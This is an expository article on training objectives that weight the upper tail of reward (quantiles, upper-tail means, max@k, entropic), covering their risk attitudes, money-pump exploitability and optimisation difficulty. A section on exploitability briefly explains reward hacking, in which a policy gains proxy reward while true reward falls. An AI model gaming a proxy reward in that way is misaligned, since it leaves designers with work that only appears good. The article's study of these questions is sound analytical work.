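# Optimising the Upper Tail of Reward Instead of Its Average: Effects, Difficulty and Exploitability

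## Average, quantile and best-of-k: the objectives defined

In reinforcement learning and decision theory, each way of acting usually produces a spread of possible rewards, so an optimiser needs a rule that turns each spread into a single number it can compare. The standard rule is the average. An upper-tail objective puts more weight on the best outcomes than the average does. Examples are a high quantile, the mean of the top tenth of outcomes, and the expected best of several attempts. The economist Charles Manski proposed quantiles as a criterion of choice in 1988. More recently, AI researchers have begun to train language models on upper-tail objectives, because people who use these models for code or research often sample many answers and keep one.

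### Policies, rewards and verifiers

A policy gives the probability of each action or answer in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over complete answers. A reward function assigns each answer a number. If the model answers the same prompt many times, the rewards vary, and Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, call their distribution the reward distribution of the policy on that prompt. In tasks with many steps, the quantity of interest is usually the return, which is the total reward of a whole run, often with later rewards discounted. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, treat the expected return as one of many summaries of the return distribution that an optimiser could maximise.

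The score that an optimiser maximises is called the proxy reward. It is meant to measure the true reward, which is what the designer cares about, but the two are rarely the same. The proxy often comes from a verifier, a program or model that scores an answer or accepts or rejects it. For code, the verifier is typically a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the output. The reward can be all-or-nothing or the fraction of tests passed. A program may pass every test and still fail on untested inputs, so the proxy and true reward can differ even where checking looks objective.

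Training usually starts from a model that already works reasonably well, the reference policy, and many methods penalise the new policy for moving away from it. The standard measure of this distance is the KL divergence, which is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of (new probability / reference probability). It is zero when the two policies agree. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly a quarter of the time and the new one three quarters of the time, with the relative frequencies among correct answers and among wrong answers unchanged. The divergence is then 0.75·log 3 − 0.25·log 3, about 0.55. The usual training objective is expected reward minus λ times this divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is used because a policy that maximises only a learned reward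 may exploit the reward model's errors.

### The objectives

Let R be the reward of one attempt. The expected reward, E[R], is the probability-weighted average of the possible rewards. The τ-quantile is the lowest reward r such that the probability of scoring r or less is at least τ, so the 0.5-quantile is the median. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) shows that choosing by the lowest or highest quantile reproduces two old rules for decisions under uncertainty, maxmin, which judges an action by its worst outcome, and maxmax, which judges it by its best.

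The upper-tail mean is the average of the best fraction α of outcomes. It is also called right-tail or optimistic CVaR, after conditional value at risk, a measure that financial firms apply to their worst outcomes. Xia, Yu and Glynn (2023), in *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes*, note that the expected reward equals α times the mean of the best fraction α plus (1−α) times the mean of the rest. (In their notation, α marks the level where the tail begins, so the share in the tail is 1−α.) If a policy raises its upper-tail mean without changing its average, the mean of its remaining outcomes must therefore fall. They also use an equivalent formula that replaces the average over the tail with a search for a single threshold y. The upper-tail mean is the minimum over y of y + E[max(R − y, 0)]/α, which is reached at the (1−α)-quantile.

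Repeated attempts lead to max@k, the expected highest reward among k independent attempts. If each attempt simply succeeds or fails, the matching quantity is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With success probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

Max@k equals pass@k when rewards are 0 or 1, and both reduce to expected reward at k = 1 (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*). In training, researchers compute these quantities for each prompt and then average over prompts, and the order matters. For example, a model that always solves one problem and never solves another has an average pass@k of 1/2 at every k, but applying the pass@k formula to its average success rate of 1/2 would give nearly 1 for large k.

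The entropic objective is (1/β) log E[exp(βR)] with β above zero. It is close to the expected reward when β is near zero, and approaches the highest reward the policy can obtain as β grows. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on a version without the factor 1/β, which doesn't change the best policy when β is fixed. For training with a KL penalty, Matrenok and colleagues give the policy that maximises expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(R/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. Substituting this policy into the penalised objective gives λ log E[exp(R/λ)], with the expectation under the reference policy, which is the reference policy's entropic objective at β = 1/λ. So when the penalty is weak, even ordinary average-reward training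 depends on how good the starting model's best answers are.

In what follows, "upper-tail objective" covers high quantiles, upper-tail means, max@k with k above 1, and entropic objectives with positive β.

### Weighted averages of quantiles

All of these objectives except the entropic one are weighted averages of the quantiles of reward. If the possible outcomes are ordered from worst to best along a scale from 0 to 1, the reward at position u is the u-quantile, Q(u). Each objective assigns a weight to every position, with the weights adding up to one, and averages Q(u) using those weights. Equal weights give the expected reward. Putting all the weight at the single position τ gives the τ-quantile. A weight of 1/α on positions above 1−α, and zero below, gives the upper-tail mean. Finance normally uses the mirror image, with a weight of 1/α on the lowest fraction α of returns, which *Risk-sensitive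 Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) lists among its examples.

For max@k the weight at position u is k·u^(k−1). GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) prove an equivalent statement in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. Drawing a reward is the same as drawing a position U uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking Q(U). Since Q never decreases, the best of k rewards is at the highest of k positions. All k positions lie below u with probability u^k, so the highest one has density k·u^(k−1). At k = 3 the weight rises from 0 at the worst outcome to 3/4 at the median and 3 at the best. At k = 10 the best tenth of outcomes has about 65% of the total weight. In effect max@k is an upper-tail mean without a sharp cutoff, so outcomes in the middle still get some weight.

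The entropic objective is not in this family because it weights an answer by the size of its reward, not by its rank. The training rule of Yuksekgonul and colleagues gives an answer with reward r the weight exp(βr)/E[exp(βR)]. At β = 2 ln 3, about 2.2, an answer with reward 1 gets nine times the weight of an answer with reward 0, however common either is.

### One example under every objective

Take two options. Option A pays 1/2 for certain. Option B pays 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0.

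| Objective | Weight at position u | Option A | Option B | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 everywhere | 0.5 | 0.25 | A |
| Median | all at u = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| 0.8-quantile | all at u = 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Upper-tail mean | 1/α above 1−α | 0.5 | 1 if α ≤ 1/4, otherwise 1/(4α) | B if α < 1/2 |
| max@k | k·u^(k−1) | 0.5 | 1 − (3/4)^k | B if k ≥ 3 |
| Entropic | depends on reward size | 0.5 | (1/β) log(3/4 + exp(β)/4) | B if β > 2 ln 3 |

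Three quarters of B's outcomes are zeros, so its quantiles are 0 up to the 0.75-quantile and 1 above it. If B's chance of winning fell from 25% to 21%, its 0.8-quantile would still be 1, but at 19% it would drop to 0. The upper-tail mean changes gradually instead. The best half of B's outcomes contains all the wins and an equal mass of zeros, so it averages 1/2 and the two options tie at α = 1/2.

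With two attempts, the expected best result from B is 1 − 9/16 = 0.4375, still below A's. With three, it is about 0.58. Under the entropic objective, B scores higher than A when 3/4 + exp(β)/4 > exp(β/2). Substituting x = exp(β/2) gives x² − 4x + 3 > 0, which factors as (x − 1)(x − 3) > 0. Since x is above 1 for any positive β, B scores higher when x > 3.

The table leaves out pass@k because A's reward is neither 0 nor 1. If only a reward of 1 counted as a pass, A would never pass and B would lead at every k, even k = 1. Turning a graded reward into pass or fail can therefore reverse a ranking even when the number of attempts stays the same.

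### Ranking and size

Applying an increasing, continuous function to every reward keeps the outcomes in the same order, so the new τ-quantile is the function applied to the old one. A decision-maker who chooses by a quantile therefore needs only a ranking of outcomes. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) contrasts this with expected utility, whose rankings are preserved only under changes of zero point and unit.

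Options A and B show the difference. Cubing every reward lowers A's to 1/8 and leaves B's unchanged. B now has the higher expected reward, 0.25 against 0.125, but A still has the higher median and B the higher 0.8-quantile. Taking square roots instead raises A's reward to about 0.71, so B needs five attempts to overtake A on max@k, up from three with the original rewards. The ranking of rewards alone determines which answer is best within a batch of attempts, but max@k averages the best reward over batches, so it still depends on how much better that answer is.

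Under the entropic objective, even the unit of reward can change whether A or B ranks higher. At β = 1, A scores 0.5 and B about 0.36, but if all rewards are multiplied by ten, A scores 5 and B about 8.6. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to choose one constant β that worked well across tasks, and they adjust it during training.

The units of a reward model's scores are mostly arbitrary, so a criterion that uses only their ranking is attractive. Matrenok and colleagues get part of this benefit while keeping max@k. They replace each raw reward with the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher, which is a win rate against the starting model, and apply max@k to that share.

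Quantiles have another advantage with heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) observes that expected utility may not be well defined for unbounded distributions with fat tails, whereas a quantile always is. But quantiles are harder to work with algebraically, partly because the quantile of a sum is not generally the sum of the quantiles. For example, the 0.7-quantile of option B is 0, but the 0.7-quantile of the sum of two independent copies of B is 1, because both copies give zero reward only 56% of the time. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) lists additivity among the properties that quantiles lack, along with the law of iterated expectation, which allows averaging in stages.

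### Chance in outcomes and uncertainty about the reward

The spread in option B comes from chance. The value of each outcome is known, but the outcome varies from draw to draw. Spread can also come from uncertainty about the reward itself. GX-Chen and colleagues call randomness over sampled outputs aleatoric and uncertainty over reward functions epistemic.

Suppose a user's request has two equally likely readings. Answer a gets a reward of 1 under the first reading and 0 under the second, and answer b gets the reverse. A model that always gives a has an expected best reward of 1/2 however many attempts it makes, because all its attempts fail if the second reading is right. A model that picks a or b at random each time has an expected best reward of 3/4 with two attempts, whichever reading is right. GX-Chen and colleagues generalise this example using an objective that takes the best attempt's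 reward under each candidate reward function, then averages over the candidates. They prove that with m equally likely reward functions, each rewarding a different single answer, the only optimal policy for more than one attempt spreads its probability evenly over the m answers. When a single known function fixes the reward of each answer, there is always an optimal policy that gives the same answer every time, even for max@k.

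Confusing the two kinds of spread can cause serious errors, because more attempts make up for bad luck but don't correct a score that is too high for the same wrong answer every time.

### Who keeps only the best attempt

The demand for upper-tail objectives comes mainly from settings where someone discards all but one result. In code generation, as Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Best of N Worlds*, a system can write many candidate programs, run the tests on each and keep the best. This is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. Theorem proving is similar, since one proof that a checker accepts is enough and failed attempts waste only computation. Li and colleagues point out that training on the mean improves the average sample, but the quality of the answer that best-of-N returns depends on the upper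 tail. If the system really makes N attempts and the score is accurate, max@N is the expected reward of the answer the user receives, so optimising it does not imply a preference for risk.

Scientific search is the most extreme case of valuing the best result over the average. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as a solution with a higher reward than the best one known. In one of their examples, the best known program for a graphics processor runs in 2,000 microseconds. Reducing that to 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but the two runtimes earn nearly the same reward, so training on the average does little to push the policy toward the faster program. The researchers accept a policy with a very low expected reward as long as it beats the record once.

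Xia and colleagues consider a different user, a manager facing wars or pandemics they cannot prevent. Such a manager might reasonably ignore a small share of very bad outcomes and maximise the average of the rest. This objective is an upper-tail mean with α close to 1, and it is much closer to the ordinary average than a search for records is.

### Two meanings of exploitability

A system can be exploitable through errors in its reward or through the trades it accepts.

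Errors in the reward allow reward hacking, in which a policy gains proxy reward while true reward stays the same or falls. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is not hackable, because no choice of rooms reverses the true order. This holds only because the robot has a few fixed plans to choose from. Skalse and colleagues show that when all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one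 of the two rates all policies equally. Almost any realistic proxy is therefore hackable, so the test does not distinguish mild dangers from severe ones. The test also compares expected rewards, whereas an optimiser that aims at the top of the proxy's distribution relies on the proxy being accurate there. Best-of-N sampling with a faulty score, for example, may select the answers that the score overrates most.

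An agent can have an error-free reward, know exactly what each outcome is worth, and still have preferences that an outsider can exploit through trades. The clearest example is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off.

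## Which gambles these objectives prefer, and whether trades can exploit them

A money pump works on an agent whose preferences between gambles become inconsistent as events unfold. Whether one can exploit upper-tail objectives therefore depends on how they rank gambles. The fullest account of these rankings is for quantiles. Manski examined the risk attitudes of quantile maximisers when he proposed the criterion. Rostek later found conditions on an agent's choices that hold exactly when the agent is maximising some quantile.

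### What a quantile maximiser ignores

In Rostek's model, an agent chooses among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world. She assumes the agent can rank all acts consistently and isn't indifferent among everything. Two more axioms make its choices fit ordinary probabilities. The distinctive axiom is that every act has a pivotal event, whose outcome determines how the agent ranks the act. Changing the other outcomes makes no difference, provided the better ones stay at least as good as the pivotal outcome and the worse ones stay no better than it. From these five axioms, Rostek derives a unique τ and, if τ is strictly between 0 and 1, a unique set of probabilities that the agent acts on.

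Suppose a gamble pays 0 with probability 50%, 2 with probability 40% and 10 with probability 10%. Its 0.8-quantile is 2, so the pivotal event is the one that pays 2. A 0.8-quantile maximiser would pay nothing to raise the top prize from 10 to 1,000, and nothing to stop the bottom outcome from falling to −1,000. It would even accept a trade that raised the middle prize to 2.01 and lowered the bottom outcome to −1,000, although this cuts the average reward from 1.8 to about −498. The trade is very profitable on average for whoever offers it, but it isn't a money pump, because the agent does slightly better in 40% of cases.

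Rostek shows that τ measures tolerance of downside risk. Suppose one gamble is more likely than another to fall below some outcome x, and also more likely to rise above it. The lower an agent's τ, the more readily it chooses the other, safer gamble. Maxmin is the most cautious case and maxmax the least. Manski had the same ordering, which doesn't depend on wealth or the size of the gamble, unlike most measures of risk aversion in expected utility theory.

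Quantile maximisers choose insurance differently from expected-utility maximisers who dislike risk. If insurers charge the average loss as a premium, the latter buy full cover. In Rostek's stylised model of American prescription-drug insurance, only the most cautious quantile maximiser (τ = 0) does so, and some agents buy no cover. She advises against using quantiles where the spread of outcomes matters.

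Ignoring extreme values can also protect a decision-maker from exaggerated reports. Rostek imagines a planner who asks citizens how dense a road network they want. If the planner builds the average of the answers, most people gain by exaggerating, and in a large population nearly everyone reports one of the two extremes. If the planner builds the median answer, honesty is at least as good as any other strategy, because raising an answer that is already above the median doesn't change the median.

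The upper-tail mean and max@k lack this protection because they depend on how high the top outcomes are. In the three-outcome gamble above, raising the top prize to 1,000 increases the mean of the best fifth from 6 to 501 and max@3 from about 3.9 to about 272. If the top prize stays at its original value and the worst outcome falls to −1,000, the upper-tail mean, like the quantile, doesn't change, but max@3 drops to about −121 because there is a one-in-eight chance that all three attempts hit the worst outcome.

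These objectives respond differently to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money now in return for an astronomically large reward that will almost certainly never arrive. A 0.9-quantile maximiser ignores any prize with a probability below 10%. An upper-tail mean multiplies the average value of such an unlikely prize by 1/α, and max@k multiplies it by about k, so agents that maximise either one are easier to tempt than an agent that maximises the average.

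### A coin toss that reverses the preference

Option A pays 1/2 for certain, and option B pays 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. A 0.8-quantile maximiser prefers B. But if a fair coin first decides whether the agent gets to play, with tails paying 0, the agent prefers A. The coin followed by B pays 1 with probability 1/8, so its 0.8-quantile is 0. The coin followed by A pays 1/2 with probability 1/2, so its 0.8-quantile is 1/2.

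This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under that axiom, an agent that prefers B to A must also prefer a lottery that gives B with probability p and pays 0 otherwise to the same lottery with A in place of B.

A trader can exploit the reversal. Suppose the agent starts with the coin followed by B. Before the toss, it pays 0.01 to swap B for A. If the coin lands tails, the agent has lost 0.01. If the coin lands heads, the agent holds A but now prefers B, so it pays another 0.01 to swap back and has lost 0.02. Either way, it ends up with what it would have had without trading, minus the fees.

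Upper-tail means and max@k can reverse in the same way. A version of the pump described later works even on an agent that looks ahead. The last column of the table below gives the most a trader can extract with that version before the toss.

| Objective | A | B | Coin, then A | Coin, then B | Largest fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | none |
| 0.8-quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | just under 0.5 |
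| Upper-tail mean, α = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.313 | just under 0.19 |
| max@3 | 0.5 | 0.578 | 0.438 | 0.330 | just under 0.11 |
| Entropic, β = 3 | 0.5 | 0.584 | 0.336 | 0.407 | none |

Letting a fair coin decide whether the gamble is played doesn't always switch the preference from B to A, but a small enough chance of playing does, for every upper-tail mean and every max@k that prefers B. When that chance is small, more than one of the k attempts is rarely played, so max@k is close to k times the expected reward, which is higher for A.

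For max@3, the reversal also depends on reapplying the formula after the coin toss. If a system actually makes three attempts, each with its own coin toss, and keeps the best result, it should judge a plan by the best of three complete runs. It then has no reason to swap back after one coin lands heads.

### Looking ahead

The simple pump assumes that the agent judges each trade as if it were the last. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of expected utility theory, considers such pumps unconvincing because an agent that loses to a trader who knows more than it does need not be irrational. He therefore requires the agent to know the whole series of offers in advance. The agent can then use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account now.

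An agent that uses backward induction avoids the simple pump. It can see that it will swap back after heads, so accepting the first trade means keeping its original gamble and paying fees. The 0.8-quantile of that plan is −0.01, while the 0.8-quantile of refusing is 0, so the agent refuses. Gustafsson makes the same observation about the best-known money pump, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and he responds by putting the payment at the start.

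His pump for violations of independence uses this idea. The agent now starts with the coin followed by A. Before the toss, the trader asks for a fee to go away. If the agent refuses and the coin lands heads, the trader will offer to swap A for B at no charge. The agent knows it would accept that offer, so refusing to pay effectively gives it the coin followed by B, which has a 0.8-quantile of 0. Paying 0.01 gives it the coin followed by A less the fee, which has a 0.8-quantile of 0.49. The agent therefore pays, although it could have kept the same gamble for nothing by refusing both offers. It would pay any fee below 0.5, which is twice the gamble's average value of 0.25.

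The agent's foresight causes the loss here. Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on how the agent would behave after making a mistake, because the agent's choice ends the dealing immediately. The argument does assume that an agent should choose only by its preferences among the options still open to it, whatever it planned earlier. He calls this decision-tree separability, and the main reply to the pump is to reject this assumption.

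### Sticking to a plan

A resolute agent plans to refuse both offers and follows that plan. After heads it keeps A, even though it would prefer B if it considered only what could still happen. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how this might work and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments.

Gustafsson considers it irrational for the agent simply to act against its preference, because its preferences are supposed to cover everything it cares about. If adopting the plan changes the preference, so that the agent now wants A, it has escaped only by giving up the criticised preference. If adopting the plan removes the ability to choose B, the agent has used an option that the original problem didn't contain, and a trader could present it with a version in which this option is missing or expensive. An agent might instead value keeping its plans, or not being pumped, for its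 own sake. Gustafsson replies that once the coin has landed heads, the reasons for the plan have gone, so this is like honouring a sunk cost. The most modest account, on which the agent follows a plan unless it prefers to depart from it, doesn't help because the agent does prefer B.

These replies concern whether the agent's preferences are rational. For someone building a system, it matters more whether the system would lose money, and commitment can prevent that loss. Suppose a program compares whole policies before the toss and then carries out the best one without recalculating. Refusing both offers has a 0.8-quantile of 0.5, paying the fee has 0.49, and refusing the fee but accepting B has 0. The program therefore refuses both and keeps A, and it doesn't need to prefer A when the coin lands heads.

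This protection applies to any objective that is a weighted average of quantiles. If one policy's reward is at least f lower than another's in every possible case, each of its quantiles is also at least f lower, and so is any weighted average of them. An agent that chooses once among all available policies will therefore never choose a sure loss over the same result without the fees. It loses this protection if it recalculates after the toss using only the rewards still to come, which is also why standard step-by-step planning goes wrong for these objectives. The protection also covers only sure losses, so the trade described earlier, with a gain of 0.01 in the middle and a loss of 1,000 at the bottom, still looks like an improvement to a 0.8-quantile maximiser that chooses its whole policy at once.

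### Why the entropic objective escapes

An agent with the entropic objective avoids the pump without needing to commit to a plan. The logarithm and the factor 1/β don't affect the order, so the objective ranks gambles by E[exp(βR)], which is expected utility with the utility function exp(βr). This function is convex, meaning that each extra unit of reward adds more utility than the one before, so the agent is risk-seeking. Tossing a fair coin to decide between a gamble and a reward of 0 halves the gamble's expected utility and adds 1/2, because a reward of 0 has utility 1. This changes every gamble's expected utility in the same way, so it can't reverse a preference. In the table, B ranks above A before and after the toss.

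Some critics argue that money-pump arguments would also count against expected-utility maximisers, which could accept an endless series of improving offers and end up worse off. In their example, each trade adds a little money, but an agent that accepts all of them must give everything back and pay extra. Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight can't be required to accept them all. If it were, it would foresee at the first trade that accepting leads to a loss, and would turn that trade down.

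An agent that avoids sure losses can still get very poor results on average. At β = 3, the entropic agent trades a guaranteed reward of 0.5 for a gamble that averages 0.25, and it will do so every time someone offers. It is also more vulnerable to Pascal's mugging than an agent that maximises the average, because the utility it assigns to a promised reward grows exponentially with the reward's size.

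### Whether AI systems would avoid exploitation

Some AI researchers have used money pumps to argue that advanced AI systems should end up acting like expected-utility maximisers. They reason that exploitable preferences are a handicap, and that developers put great effort into removing handicaps. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) rejects this argument as applied to AI systems with roughly human-level abilities.

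He points out that exploitable preferences do no harm unless someone exploits them. To do so, a trader must know the preferences, have a motive, and be able to supply the goods. People usually take advantage of others through false information, better knowledge of a market, economic pressure or threats, and a system that satisfied every axiom of expected utility theory would still be vulnerable to all of these. Some institutions also do well under competition despite exploitable procedures. Company boards, for example, often decide by majority vote, which can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even though every member's preferences are consistent.

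Immunity also has drawbacks. Effort spent making a system's preferences consistent could instead make it better at something else. Acting exactly like an expected-utility maximiser is computationally intractable for a system with a detailed picture of the world. An AI that trains its own successor may have a reason to leave the successor's preferences inconsistent, since a consistent successor might spend resources on things the original system doesn't want. Bales thinks these drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits of full immunity. He expects at most some pressure towards consistency, strongest in situations that come up often and carry a serious risk of exploitation.

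For upper-tail objectives, the coin pump is a fairly minor practical danger because it needs a trader who knows τ or k and can control both the coin and the timing of the offers. Bales raises the possibility that an adversary might obtain an AI system's source code, which would make τ or k easier to learn. Unfavourable gambles are a more ordinary risk, because a seller only has to notice that the agent overpays for long shots.

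### Many bets at once

An agent that overpays for one long shot may be more careful when it considers a thousand of them together. Armstrong (2015), in *Median utility rather than mean?*, argues that an agent should choose a single policy for all its decisions and rank policies by their median utility. Since the agent makes only one choice, he says, the independence axiom doesn't apply. A distribution's median is always within one standard deviation of its mean. When an agent faces many independent decisions, the standard deviation of the total usually shrinks relative to its mean, so a median maximiser should come to act much like a mean maximiser, though it would still turn down a single Pascal's mugging.

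Armstrong's test case is wearing a seatbelt. If the lifetime risk of a fatal crash is below one half, a median maximiser never wears one, because the median outcome is survival either way and the belt is a small nuisance. Armstrong accepts that this is ridiculous, but says it comes from looking at seatbelts alone. People face many small risks, which together would push the chance of death above one half, so the agent takes most precautions. It still tolerates a chance of death just under 50%, and by the same reasoning a 0.9-quantile maximiser would tolerate any chance under 90%.

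Several commenters were unconvinced. One described a policy with three possible outcomes: one pony, two ponies, or a universe converted into paperclips. The median outcome can be one pony, however bad the paperclips are. Another pointed out that a median maximiser gains nothing by insuring its house if a fire would put it in the bottom half of outcomes with or without a payout. The same commenter argued that a rule that fails on simple isolated problems can't be trusted on complicated ones, and asked why anyone should use the median if its main merit is that it approximates the mean. Commenters also objected that sums of rewards with very heavy tails need not approach a bell curve, and that real decisions affect one another, so their results don't simply add up. Armstrong replied that the median's failures in isolated cases are easy to construct but become rarer as decisions accumulate, though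 he agreed that it isn't clear what a median maximiser converges to in the real world.

High quantiles add a bias towards risk, and a simple bet shows how quickly it fades. Each bet costs 0.30 and pays 1 with probability 0.25, so it loses 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.433. If an agent makes m independent bets, the normal approximation puts the 0.9-quantile of its total winnings at

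−0.05m + 1.28 × 0.433 × √m.

This is highest when √m = 1.28 × 0.433 / 0.10, or about 5.5, so the agent makes about 31 bets. It will make 31 whether the seller offers a hundred or a million. Its average loss is about 1.5, which it accepts for a roughly equal gain at the 0.9-quantile. (Wins come in whole numbers, so the exact figures are bumpier: 20, 30 and 40 bets all give a 0.9-quantile of 2.0.)

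A seller could do better by lowering the price. The agent will take all n bets if each costs at most about 0.28/√n more than its average value, which is 0.028 for a hundred bets and 0.0028 for ten thousand. Although the markup per bet shrinks, the seller's total expected profit grows from about 2.8 to about 28. A median maximiser is much safer. In Armstrong's version of the bet, which pays £1 or nothing, its expected loss compared with a mean maximiser stays below £1 however many bets there are.

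These results assume that the agent evaluates all the bets together. If it evaluates each bet separately, the 0.9-quantile of a single bet is a gain of 0.70, so it accepts every time. After a thousand bets it has lost 50 on average and is almost certain to be behind. An entropic agent does no better when it considers the bets together. The entropic value of a sum of independent rewards is the sum of their entropic values, so the agent takes either all the bets or none. At β = 1 each chance of winning is worth about 0.36 to it, more than the price of 0.30, so it takes all of them.

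The calculation also assumes that the agent fixes the number of bets in advance. If it can watch its running total, it can bet until it is 4 ahead and then stop. This policy has a 0.9-quantile of at least 4, twice what any of those fixed numbers achieves. The expected value of exp(0.494 × total) stays at 1 as the agent bets, and the total can't overshoot 4 by more than 0.6. The chance of ever reaching 4 is therefore at least exp(−0.494 × 4.6), about 10.3%, and a limit of a thousand bets barely reduces it. In more than 85% of runs the total never reaches 4, so the agent makes all thousand bets and loses about 50 on average. Even a median maximiser gains from betting until it is 0.7 ahead, which happens in more than half of runs. Making many bets brings a high quantile close to the average only if the agent can't adjust its betting to its results, because otherwise it can concentrate its losses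 in the part of the distribution that doesn't affect the quantile.

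## When the optimisation problem is convex and when it is not

In the betting examples, we assumed that the agent can find its best policy. How hard that is depends on the objective and on what the optimiser can change. The same objective can have a single peak when the optimiser varies the probabilities of fixed options, but a great many peaks when it divides a budget between those options.

### One peak or many

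A function is concave if its value at any weighted average of two points is at least the same weighted average of its values at those points. Its graph is shaped like a dome. A convex function satisfies the reverse inequality, and its graph is shaped like a bowl. Linear functions are both concave and convex.

Suppose that any weighted average of two allowed choices is also allowed, and that the objective is concave. From any point below the maximum, the objective then rises immediately along the straight path towards the maximum, so there are no lower peaks where an optimiser that only moves uphill could get stuck.

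A convex objective is easy to minimise for the same reason, but it can be hard to maximise. Its highest value is at a corner of the allowed set. A corner is an allowed choice that isn't an average of two others. There can be very many corners, and many of them can be local maxima. For example, if an investor must spend a whole budget on 30 assets, with at most 10% in each, every corner puts 10% in each of ten assets, and there are about 30 million ways to choose those ten.

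### Varying the probabilities of fixed options

When the options are fixed and the optimiser chooses only how often to pick each one, the expected reward is linear in the probabilities and the upper-tail mean is concave in them. The upper-tail mean is the minimum over y of y + E[max(R − y, 0)]/α. For each fixed y, this expression is linear in the probabilities, and the minimum of linear functions is concave.

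For max@k, let F(r) be the probability that one attempt scores r or less. If rewards lie between a and b, then

max@k = a + ∫ (1 − F(r)^k) dr, with the integral running from a to b.

Matrenok and colleagues prove that the integral of 1 − F(r)^k over r is concave in the policy's probabilities. F(r) is linear in those probabilities, 1 − u^k is a concave function of u, and integration preserves concavity. The entropic objective is also concave, because it is a positive constant times the logarithm of a linear function.

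Suppose each of two attempts independently draws option B (1 with probability 1/4, otherwise 0) with probability w, and option A (a certain 1/2) otherwise. One attempt scores 0 with probability 0.75w, and 1/2 or less with probability 1 − 0.25w. Putting these into the integral gives

max@2 = 0.5 + 0.25w − 0.3125w².

This has one peak, at w = 0.4, where max@2 is 0.55, compared with 0.50 for A alone and 0.4375 for B alone. Mixing helps because an attempt at A provides a fallback if the other attempt tries B and fails.

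The upper-tail mean can favour mixing even more strongly. At α = 1/2, A and B each have an upper-tail mean of 0.5, but drawing B two thirds of the time gives about 0.67, with no zeros in the best half of outcomes. Under the entropic objective, by contrast, a mixture is never better than its best component, because this objective ranks gambles by expected utility.

Xia and colleagues found the same effect in a decision process with three states and three actions per state. They maximised the mean of the best 30% of per-step rewards over the long run. The best policy without randomisation scored 92.67, while the best policy overall scored 93.24 by choosing at random between two actions in one state. They prove that randomising between two actions in a single state is always enough to reach the optimum. Because the problem is concave in the long-run frequencies of states and actions, they could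 solve it with a linear program whose size grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. This works because they score each step's reward separately, whereas the upper tail of a total over many steps is harder to plan for.

Matrenok and colleagues show that adding a KL penalty to the max@k objective gives it exactly one best policy, because the negative of the KL divergence is strictly concave. For pass@k, they find this policy by solving a single equation for the success probability on each prompt.

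A mixture's quantile always lies between the quantiles of its parts, a property called quasi-linearity. If a policy draws B with probability w, its 0.8-quantile is 1/2 for every w up to 0.8, and 1 above that. The quantile is flat around w = 0.3, so an optimiser that starts there has no local information about which way to move, even though there are no strict local maxima below the global maximum.

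*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) avoids the plateau by working with probabilities. (Value-at-risk is the financial term for a quantile.) A policy's τ-quantile is above a target exactly when its probability of scoring at or below the target is less than τ. For a fixed target, that probability is linear in the policy's probabilities, so it can guide the search. In the example, the search starts with A and a target of 1/2. Switching to B lowers the probability of scoring 1/2 or less from 1 to 0.75, which is below 0.8, so the quantile rises to 1. No policy scores above 1, so the search stops. Xia and Pan prove that some policy without randomisation is always optimal for quantiles of long-run per-step reward, which is not the case for upper-tail means.

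### Dividing a budget between options

Suppose instead that an investor puts half the budget into each of two independent copies of B. The payoff is 1 if both win, 1/2 if one wins and 0 if neither does. Choosing one copy at random would leave the distribution of rewards unchanged, but splitting the budget makes both extremes less likely. Wang and Wu (2022) similarly note in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions* that combining two random losses tends to reduce variance, while choosing at random between two distributions tends to increase it.

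The table compares putting the whole budget into one copy of B with splitting it between two.

| Objective | In the probabilities | In the payoffs | All in one B | Half in each of two Bs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | linear | linear | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8-quantile | quasi-linear | neither | 1 | 0.5 |
| Upper-tail mean, α = 0.4 | concave | convex | 0.625 | 0.578 |
| max@3 | concave | convex | 0.578 | 0.499 |
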